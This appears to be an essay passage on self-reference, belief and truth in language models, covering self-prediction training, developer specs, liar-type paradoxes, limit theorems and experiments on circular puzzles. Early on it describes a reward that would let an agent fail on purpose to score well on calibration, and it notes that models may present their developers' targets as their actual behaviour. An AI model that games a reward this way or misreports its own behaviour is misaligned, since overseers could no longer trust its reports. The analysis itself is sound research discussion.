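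Training on a model's own results gives it evidence about itself. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to state, at each step of a task, its confidence c that it would eventually succeed. With Y = 1 for success and Y = 0 for failure, the reward for accuracy is

1 − (c − Y)²

By itself, this reward would encourage the same manipulation as the newspaper's forecasts of a bank run. The agent could fail on purpose, predict failure and earn the maximum of 1. But the training also rewards success. An agent that tries, succeeds with probability p and honestly states c = p earns on average 1 − p(1 − p) for accuracy and p for success. The total is 1 + p², which is more than the agent would earn by failing on purpose whenever p > 0.

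On simulated household tasks, the training reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the success rate. The agent learned to recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was less able to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task, so it had mainly learned which tasks were hard for it. Hathidara also trained the model on recorded runs from three environments. In two of them, a formula using only the step number and output length ranked the steps better than the trained confidence did.

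The household experiment used results from the version of the agent being trained at the time, so the evidence stayed up to date. A later change to the model or its tools could make the learned estimates wrong again.

*KnowRL* (2025) needs less outside evidence. The model generates tasks that it confidently classifies as feasible or infeasible, guided by a few verified examples, and training rewards it when its judgments agree with each other. This agreement is a weak substitute for actual task results, because the same training would also reward the stable but inaccurate self-descriptions that Blandfort and Pawar recorded.

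### What developers publish about intended behaviour

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Most of it is direct instructions to the model, including a "chain of command" for deciding between conflicting instructions. A model can learn from such a document how to talk about its abilities, but not how often it will succeed at a particular task.

OpenAI's Model Spec can also become a source of false self-descriptions. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the document is "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly today". It partly describes current behaviour and partly sets a target for training. A model that repeats the document when a user asks how it behaves may therefore describe a target it has not reached. OpenAI can measure the difference because it evaluates its models against the document, but a user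 who has only the model's answer cannot.

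## How much self-reference a system needs, and whether the theorems bind language models

An assistant may want to output both "some of my beliefs are false" and "everything I output, I believe". The formal proposals allow these remarks to different degrees. A third sentence, "I will not output this sentence", reveals a limit that none of them removes. Call it W:

W ↔ ¬Output("W")

W is not a paradox by itself, because it is false if the assistant ever outputs it and true otherwise. A contradiction needs two further rules: whatever the assistant outputs is true, and it outputs whatever it proves. If the assistant output W, W would be true by the first rule, which means the assistant would not have output it. The assistant can therefore prove that it will not output W. That proves W, so by the second rule the assistant outputs it. An assistant that reasons by the first rule therefore cannot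 output everything it proves.

In the table, "Output" is an ordinary word for what the assistant prints. "At worst" refers to the case where the assistant has no false beliefs, except possibly the belief that it has one.

| Proposal | "Some of my beliefs are false" | "Everything I output, I believe" | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarski's levels | Expressible for one level at a time, with ordinary logic. The speaker must know the level of the mistake. | Expressible for outputs below its own level. It cannot cover itself. | Expressible, with ordinary logic, unless Output has levels too. |
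| Operators with variables for propositions | Expressible, with ordinary logic. No rule leads from a sentence's name to the sentence. | The same, but some outputs may turn out to express nothing. | One can assume p ↔ ¬Op, but cannot construct such a p. |
| Rules for safe sentences only | Expressible. The rules cover it with a guard, which leaves out mistaken generalisations about beliefs. | Expressible. The guard leaves out outputs like this one. | Expressible, and the rules cover it. |
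| Truth-value gaps | Expressible. At worst it has no truth value. | Expressible, with ordinary logic. Rules for belief must come from elsewhere. | Expressible, with ordinary logic. |
| "True" as "grounded and true" | Expressible. At worst it holds but is not True. | Expressible, with ordinary logic. If belief means provability, the system cannot express general trust in its beliefs. | Expressible, with ordinary logic. |
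| Sentences both true and false | Expressible. At worst it is both, and some everyday inferences fail. | Expressible. The system needs a default rule for those inferences. | The same. |
| Degrees of truth | Expressible. At worst it is half true. Some infinite families of sentences have no values. | Expressible. Rules for belief must come from elsewhere. | Expressible, with ordinary logic. |
| Probabilities | Expressible for a finite list of beliefs. No truth predicate covers the whole language. | Expressible with a threshold for "believe". The system is unsure about sentences exactly at the threshold. | Expressible. The system may be unsure whether it will output W. |
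| Reasoning in steps | Expressible about earlier beliefs, one step late. | Expressible about earlier outputs. | Expressible. The system may have to repair a contradiction. |

The four proposals that change the meaning of "true" differ mainly in the first column, because the other two sentences do not contain the word. These proposals are little help to a designer who wants the assistant to vouch for its own sincerity, since that requires rules for belief.

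Probabilities suit the modest remark best. Suppose the assistant has 100 independent beliefs and gives each a probability of 0.95. The probability that all of them are true is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the assistant should be 99.4% sure that it is wrong somewhere. To express this, it only needs to join the denials of its 100 beliefs with "or". If the assistant outputs exactly those sentences to which it gives a probability above 0.9, W is equivalent to "my probability for this sentence is at most 0.9". The reflection principle then sets that probability at exactly 0.9. The assistant therefore does not output W, which makes W true, but the assistant remains unsure of it.

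Someone who accepts that some contradictions are true could keep both rules about output, but would then have to believe that the assistant both printed W and did not print it. A contradiction about what was printed is harder to believe than one about whether a sentence is true.

### Correcting errors

Perlis argued in 1985 that a system in a complex environment will make mistakes and must be able to call its own statements false. Suppose a program learns that Tweety is a bird, concludes that she can fly, and then learns that she cannot. Some systems of the time deleted the old conclusion, which left no record of the mistake to reason about. Perlis wanted a reasoner that remembers its former belief, concludes that "all my beliefs are true" was false, and suspects that it is still false.

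He thought that even deletion depends on being able to consider that a statement may be untrue. But a designer can make that judgement once, when writing the deletion rule, and the program then needs no word for it. To learn from the mistake, the program does need a record. For a single mistake, an operator with a time attached is enough, as in "at step 4 I believed that Tweety can fly, and she cannot". To estimate how often it is wrong about birds, the program needs variables that range over its past beliefs about birds, which a guarded quantifier provides.

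The belief "whatever the door sensor leads me to believe is true" is a harder case. It generalises about the system's own beliefs, and a system that corrects its errors has to be able to give it up. "Some of my beliefs are false" should cover it, but a guard that admits only regular sentences leaves it out. The designer can add a second guard for such generalisations and a third for generalisations about those. This brings levels back, but a few are probably enough for a machine that deals with birds and sensors. So error correction is a good reason to give a system names, variables and a memory of past beliefs, but it does not show that the system needs a predicate that applies to every sentence, including the one in which it occurs.

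### Depth and generality

Bolander worked on restricted predicates in 2003, but by the time of a 2014 MIRI interview, *Thomas Bolander on self-reference and agent introspection*, he had come to prefer modal operators because they avoid the paradoxes and often make computation easier. He suspected that computational agents could do without the self-referential sentences that modal operators rule out. Children begin to master beliefs about beliefs at around four and a further level at seven or eight. Adults seldom reason beyond the third level, or at most the fourth. People still manage quite advanced social reasoning, so a machine with a fixed limit on levels might too.

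He acknowledged that such a machine would fail at some problems, such as the muddy children puzzle. Some children in a group have mud on their foreheads, and each child can see the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone knows she is muddy. If only Ann is muddy, she sees no mud and knows at once. If Ann and Beth are both muddy, neither knows at first. Beth then reasons that Ann would have known if Beth were clean, so Beth must be muddy. Each additional muddy child requires another level of reasoning about what the others know, so a machine limited to four levels fails when more than four children are muddy.

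The evidence from psychology concerns how deeply people nest beliefs, but Perlis was concerned with how general their beliefs are. "Some of my beliefs are false" is hard to express because it covers beliefs of every depth, not because it is deeply nested, and a person who never nests beliefs more than four levels deep can still mean it. Bolander conceded much of this when the interviewer asked for examples. Most of the cases in his thesis involve statements about all or some of an agent's beliefs, which he said need at least first-order modal logic. He had moved to propositional modal logic, which has no quantifiers, to study how knowledge changes when an agent acts, not because he found such statements unimportant.

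The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A planning robot that must work out what a nurse believes about its plans can use operators. An assistant that must vouch for its outputs or estimate its own error rate needs to quantify over sentences. Neither argument shows that a statement about the assistant's outputs must also cover itself. The strongest reason to want it to is convenience, since a speaker would not have to know in advance what the statement covers.

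### What self-improvement requires

Self-reference may also matter for building systems that improve themselves. The mathematician John von Neumann observed that machines below a certain complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build others that are equally or more complex. Starting from this observation, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) conjecture in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that self-improvement has a similar threshold, which a system crosses when it can simulate its own operation well enough to direct changes to itself.

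Their formal model is a program that has its own code, by Kleene's recursion theorem. It simulates that code for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result, and outputs a modified program, which then does the same. Zhang and colleagues prove two main results about it:

- Starting from such a program, some finite series of modifications leads to any program whatever.
- Any finite, self-contained program that can direct its own modification without restriction must contain a description of its whole working part and a means of reading that description.

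Zhang and colleagues' results are about which changes a program can make to itself, not whether those changes are improvements. One lemma in their appendix uses an evaluator that accepts every change and an operator that works through all possible texts in order. Such a program would eventually reach an excellent version of part of itself, but also every useless one. They also prove that no general method can decide whether a change is an improvement, which is why their program judges only a limited simulation. They state that the threshold remains a conjecture and that the results do not guarantee better performance.

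The second result also leaves out systems that improve only part of themselves or rely on outside help. An agent that rewrites its instructions while its model stays fixed could become much better at its work without satisfying the definition. Zhang and colleagues report no new experiments on language models, but they review earlier ones and conclude that current models show only fragments of the required self-knowledge. Even if the conjecture is right, it requires only that a system have a usable description of its own code. A quine has such a description without any word for "true" or "believed", so the liar paradox does not arise for it.

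### Checking the premises against a language model

Buono's draft *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) claims that every consistent and sufficiently expressive finite system has a theorem about its own limits that it cannot produce. Buono applies this to AI and infers that when a model outputs "I have limitations in generalization", the statement came from people outside the model, not from the model's own reasoning.

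Buono treats a language model as a formal system by fixing its weights and having it always choose the most probable token. Each possible text then has a rule that extends it by one token. A model can read only a limited amount of text, so there are finitely many rules, and together they form an enormous lookup table. This construction is legitimate, but its rules continue texts, whereas the theorems concern conclusions drawn from axioms.

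A set of assertions is closed under deduction if it contains everything that follows from its members. A language model's outputs are not closed in this way. It can accept A in one conversation and "if A, then B" in another, and reject B in a third. Each theorem also has other requirements:

| Result | What the proof needs | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Tarski's theorem | Names for the system's own sentences, every instance of the truth schema, and closure under classical logic | It can name its sentences. Nothing makes it accept every instance or draw every conclusion. |
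| Montague's theorem | The system's knowledge is true, and it knows this, elementary arithmetic and whatever follows from what it knows | If "knows" means "outputs", the first condition fails, and so does the last. |
| Thomason's theorem | The system trusts its beliefs, knows what they are, believes arithmetic and whatever follows from its beliefs, and believes no contradiction | Its answers to different prompts can conflict, and they are not closed under deduction. |
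| Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem | Axioms that a program can list, enough arithmetic, proofs that a program can check, and, for Gödel's theorem, consistency | It has no list of axioms. A program can compute its outputs, but they are not theorems. |
| The argument against perfect prediction | The system can consult a prediction of its output and do the opposite | It can do this if it follows an instruction to contradict a prediction in its prompt. |

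Buono concedes that a model may contradict itself across prompts, and claims consistency only for a single run. Even that consistency depends on conditions outside the model. In *Phantom Paradoxes*, Bae (2026) gave logic puzzles to four open models with fixed weights, always taking the most probable token. Bae first ran the puzzles in batches, then reran 256 of them one at a time, and the final answer changed in 81 cases.

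An inconsistent system derives everything only if it is closed under classical logic. Buono's argument that inconsistency would only make things worse depends on this closure, so it does not apply to language models. A model that gives two incompatible dates for a battle does not go on to assert that a door is both open and closed. If we built a formal theory from all the model's outputs and everything that classically follows from them, it would contain every sentence, and we would learn nothing from it about how the model behaves.

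Buono grants that a language model may be unable to represent its own rules in the way the diagonal lemma requires, in which case his main theorem does not apply to it. But elsewhere in the draft he claims the result for every finite system, "regardless of" its expressive power. He argues that a system with a representation of itself would need an infinite series of representations inside one another. The quine is a counterexample, since one line of Python contains everything needed to reconstruct that line.

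His fallback is to combine the model with a verifier, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs. If the verifier uses a consistent theory with enough arithmetic, some sentences have neither a proof nor a refutation that it will accept. This is correct, but the limit comes from the verifier's axioms, so it would be the same if a person wrote the proofs, and a better model could not remove it. The model can still output an unprovable sentence without a proof. If it samples its tokens at random and excludes none of them, every text that fits in its window has, in principle, some chance of appearing.

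### Diagonal arguments that remain

The argument from W applies to language models because it requires neither axioms nor closure. Let W be about a particular model, with fixed weights and a fixed way of choosing tokens. If the model ever outputs W as an assertion, it has asserted something false. If it never does, W is true and the model never asserts it. So no model can assert every truth its language can express without also asserting something false. Further training doesn't remove this limit, because the new model has its own W.

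This limit is real but harmless, since nobody needs a model to assert W. A more substantial version is that no program can list all the true sentences of arithmetic without including false ones. This again does not depend on closure under deduction, so any method of producing mathematical claims with a model must miss some truths of arithmetic or produce some errors, as long as a program can carry out the method. The missed truths may not be ones that mathematicians know or want to know.

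The argument about prediction also applies. No general predictor can correctly tell every model its next answer beforehand, because some models will contradict what they are told. Classical results about computation apply to agents that can store unlimited notes and run programs, so no general method can decide, for every such agent and task, whether the agent will ever finish. These results limit only universal methods. A developer can still predict a particular model accurately, especially if the model does not see the prediction.

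### Whether Tarski's theorem limits interpretation

Tarski's theorem suggests a possible limit on interpretability research, which tries to determine what an AI system's internal states represent. A complete account of what those states mean would include the conditions under which they are true. Under the theorem, a sufficiently rich classical language can define truth for weaker languages but not for itself. If people are to an AI as a metalanguage is to an object language, they might be able to interpret only systems that are in some sense weaker than themselves. A theory of truth that avoids Tarski's conclusion, such as one based on Łukasiewicz's logic, might then help people interpret an AI that is as capable as they are.

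This argument's weak point is its comparison between languages and minds. In Tarski's theorem, a stronger language is one with more expressive power, and an AI can be much better at mathematics than its interpreters while using the same mathematical language. The theorem also rules out only a single definition of truth that covers every sentence of the language. Arithmetic can define truth for all its sentences up to any fixed level of logical complexity, and an interpreter who needs more can choose a higher level. People also don't need a definition of truth for a language to understand each other in it, as two people who speak only English show.

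Interpretability researchers mostly ask narrower questions. To find out how models represent truth, Bae recorded their activations on 64 true and 64 false statements, such as "the sum of 35 and 34 equals 70". The difference between the average activations for true and false statements gives a direction in activation space. On statements left out of this calculation, position along the best such direction separated true from false almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.977 in every model. The method required labelled examples but no general definition of truth.

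The limit may matter to an interpreter who wants a guarantee about everything an equally expressive AI could assert, including claims about the interpreter's own theory of what the AI means. The AI's assertions and the interpreter's verdicts could then refer to each other, like the sentences on the two sides of the postcard. The interpreter could leave such cases undecided, as Kripke does, or assign them intermediate values. Either way, the interpreter could still discover that an AI intends to delete a file.

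### Liar sentences and language models

If the theorems do not determine how a language model treats the liar sentence, we need experiments to find out. An early test, *I am a Strange Dataset* (2024), asked models about self-referential statements. It also rewrote 95 of them to describe another sentence instead of themselves. GPT-4 wrongly accepted one rewritten statement because it judged that every word in the other sentence was repeated. Some apparent failures to handle self-reference may therefore be failures to count or compare words.

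Bae separated self-reference from contradiction. Take three statements:

- A: "B is true."
- B: "C is false."
- C: "A is false and B is true."

Statements A, B and C refer to one another in a circle, but exactly one assignment of truth values works, with A and B true and C false. Anyone who tries to settle A by looking at B, then C, then A again will never finish. Kripke's stages would not give these statements truth values either. A solver has to check each of the eight possible assignments as a whole.

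The main test used 56 larger puzzles of this kind, each with a single solution. Bae also made a version of each puzzle that replaced some references with "true" or "false", which broke the circle and left the solution unchanged. Models could answer that the statement in question was true, false, undetermined or part of an inconsistent system. On average, they wrongly answered "inconsistent" 31 percentage points more often for the circular version. This gap was 57 points for Gemma 2 9B and 44 for Llama 3.3 70B, but only 12 for each of the other two models, and one of those 12-point gaps could be due to chance. On average, the models solved 32% of the circular puzzles and 72% of the non-circular versions.

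Difficulty does not explain the error. Bae also rewrote the circular puzzles as conditions on bits, without statements about truth. Models solved only 18% of these, yet they answered "inconsistent" 36 points less often than for the circular puzzles. The models seem to have learned that circular statements about truth are paradoxical. That rule gives the right answer for the liar but the wrong one for the three statements above.

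The Qwen model classified some kinds of self-referential sentence correctly but not others. It correctly called every liar sentence inconsistent and every version of "This sentence is true" undetermined. But it also called all eight sentences like "Both are the case: this very sentence is true; this very sentence is false" inconsistent. Such a sentence asserts a contradiction, so it is simply false.

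A test that contains only real paradoxes would reward a model for calling every circular statement paradoxical. Bae therefore recommends also including circular puzzles that have a solution, along with versions in which the circle is broken.

None of this shows that circular sentences disrupt a model's processing. Zhang and colleagues cite preliminary work by Bae in which paradoxical prompts appeared to collapse a model's attention, which is how it weights earlier tokens. But in Bae's larger test, circular and non-circular puzzles differed by less than 0.001 on a measure of attention that runs from 0 to 1. The models tested had 8 to 70 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the most capable current systems.

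"Everything I output, I believe" raises a different problem, which Moore noticed in 1942. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, because to assert something is to vouch that you believe it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models on such sentences. The models largely recognised them as odd, even in unfamiliar forms, but their written reasoning suggested that they were recalling the paradox and applying rules about it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models appear to have learned a fact about these sentences rather than a requirement that speakers must meet. A model could therefore judge Moore's sentence correctly, and output "everything I output, I believe" when a user asks, even if nothing in the model makes its outputs depend on what it believes.
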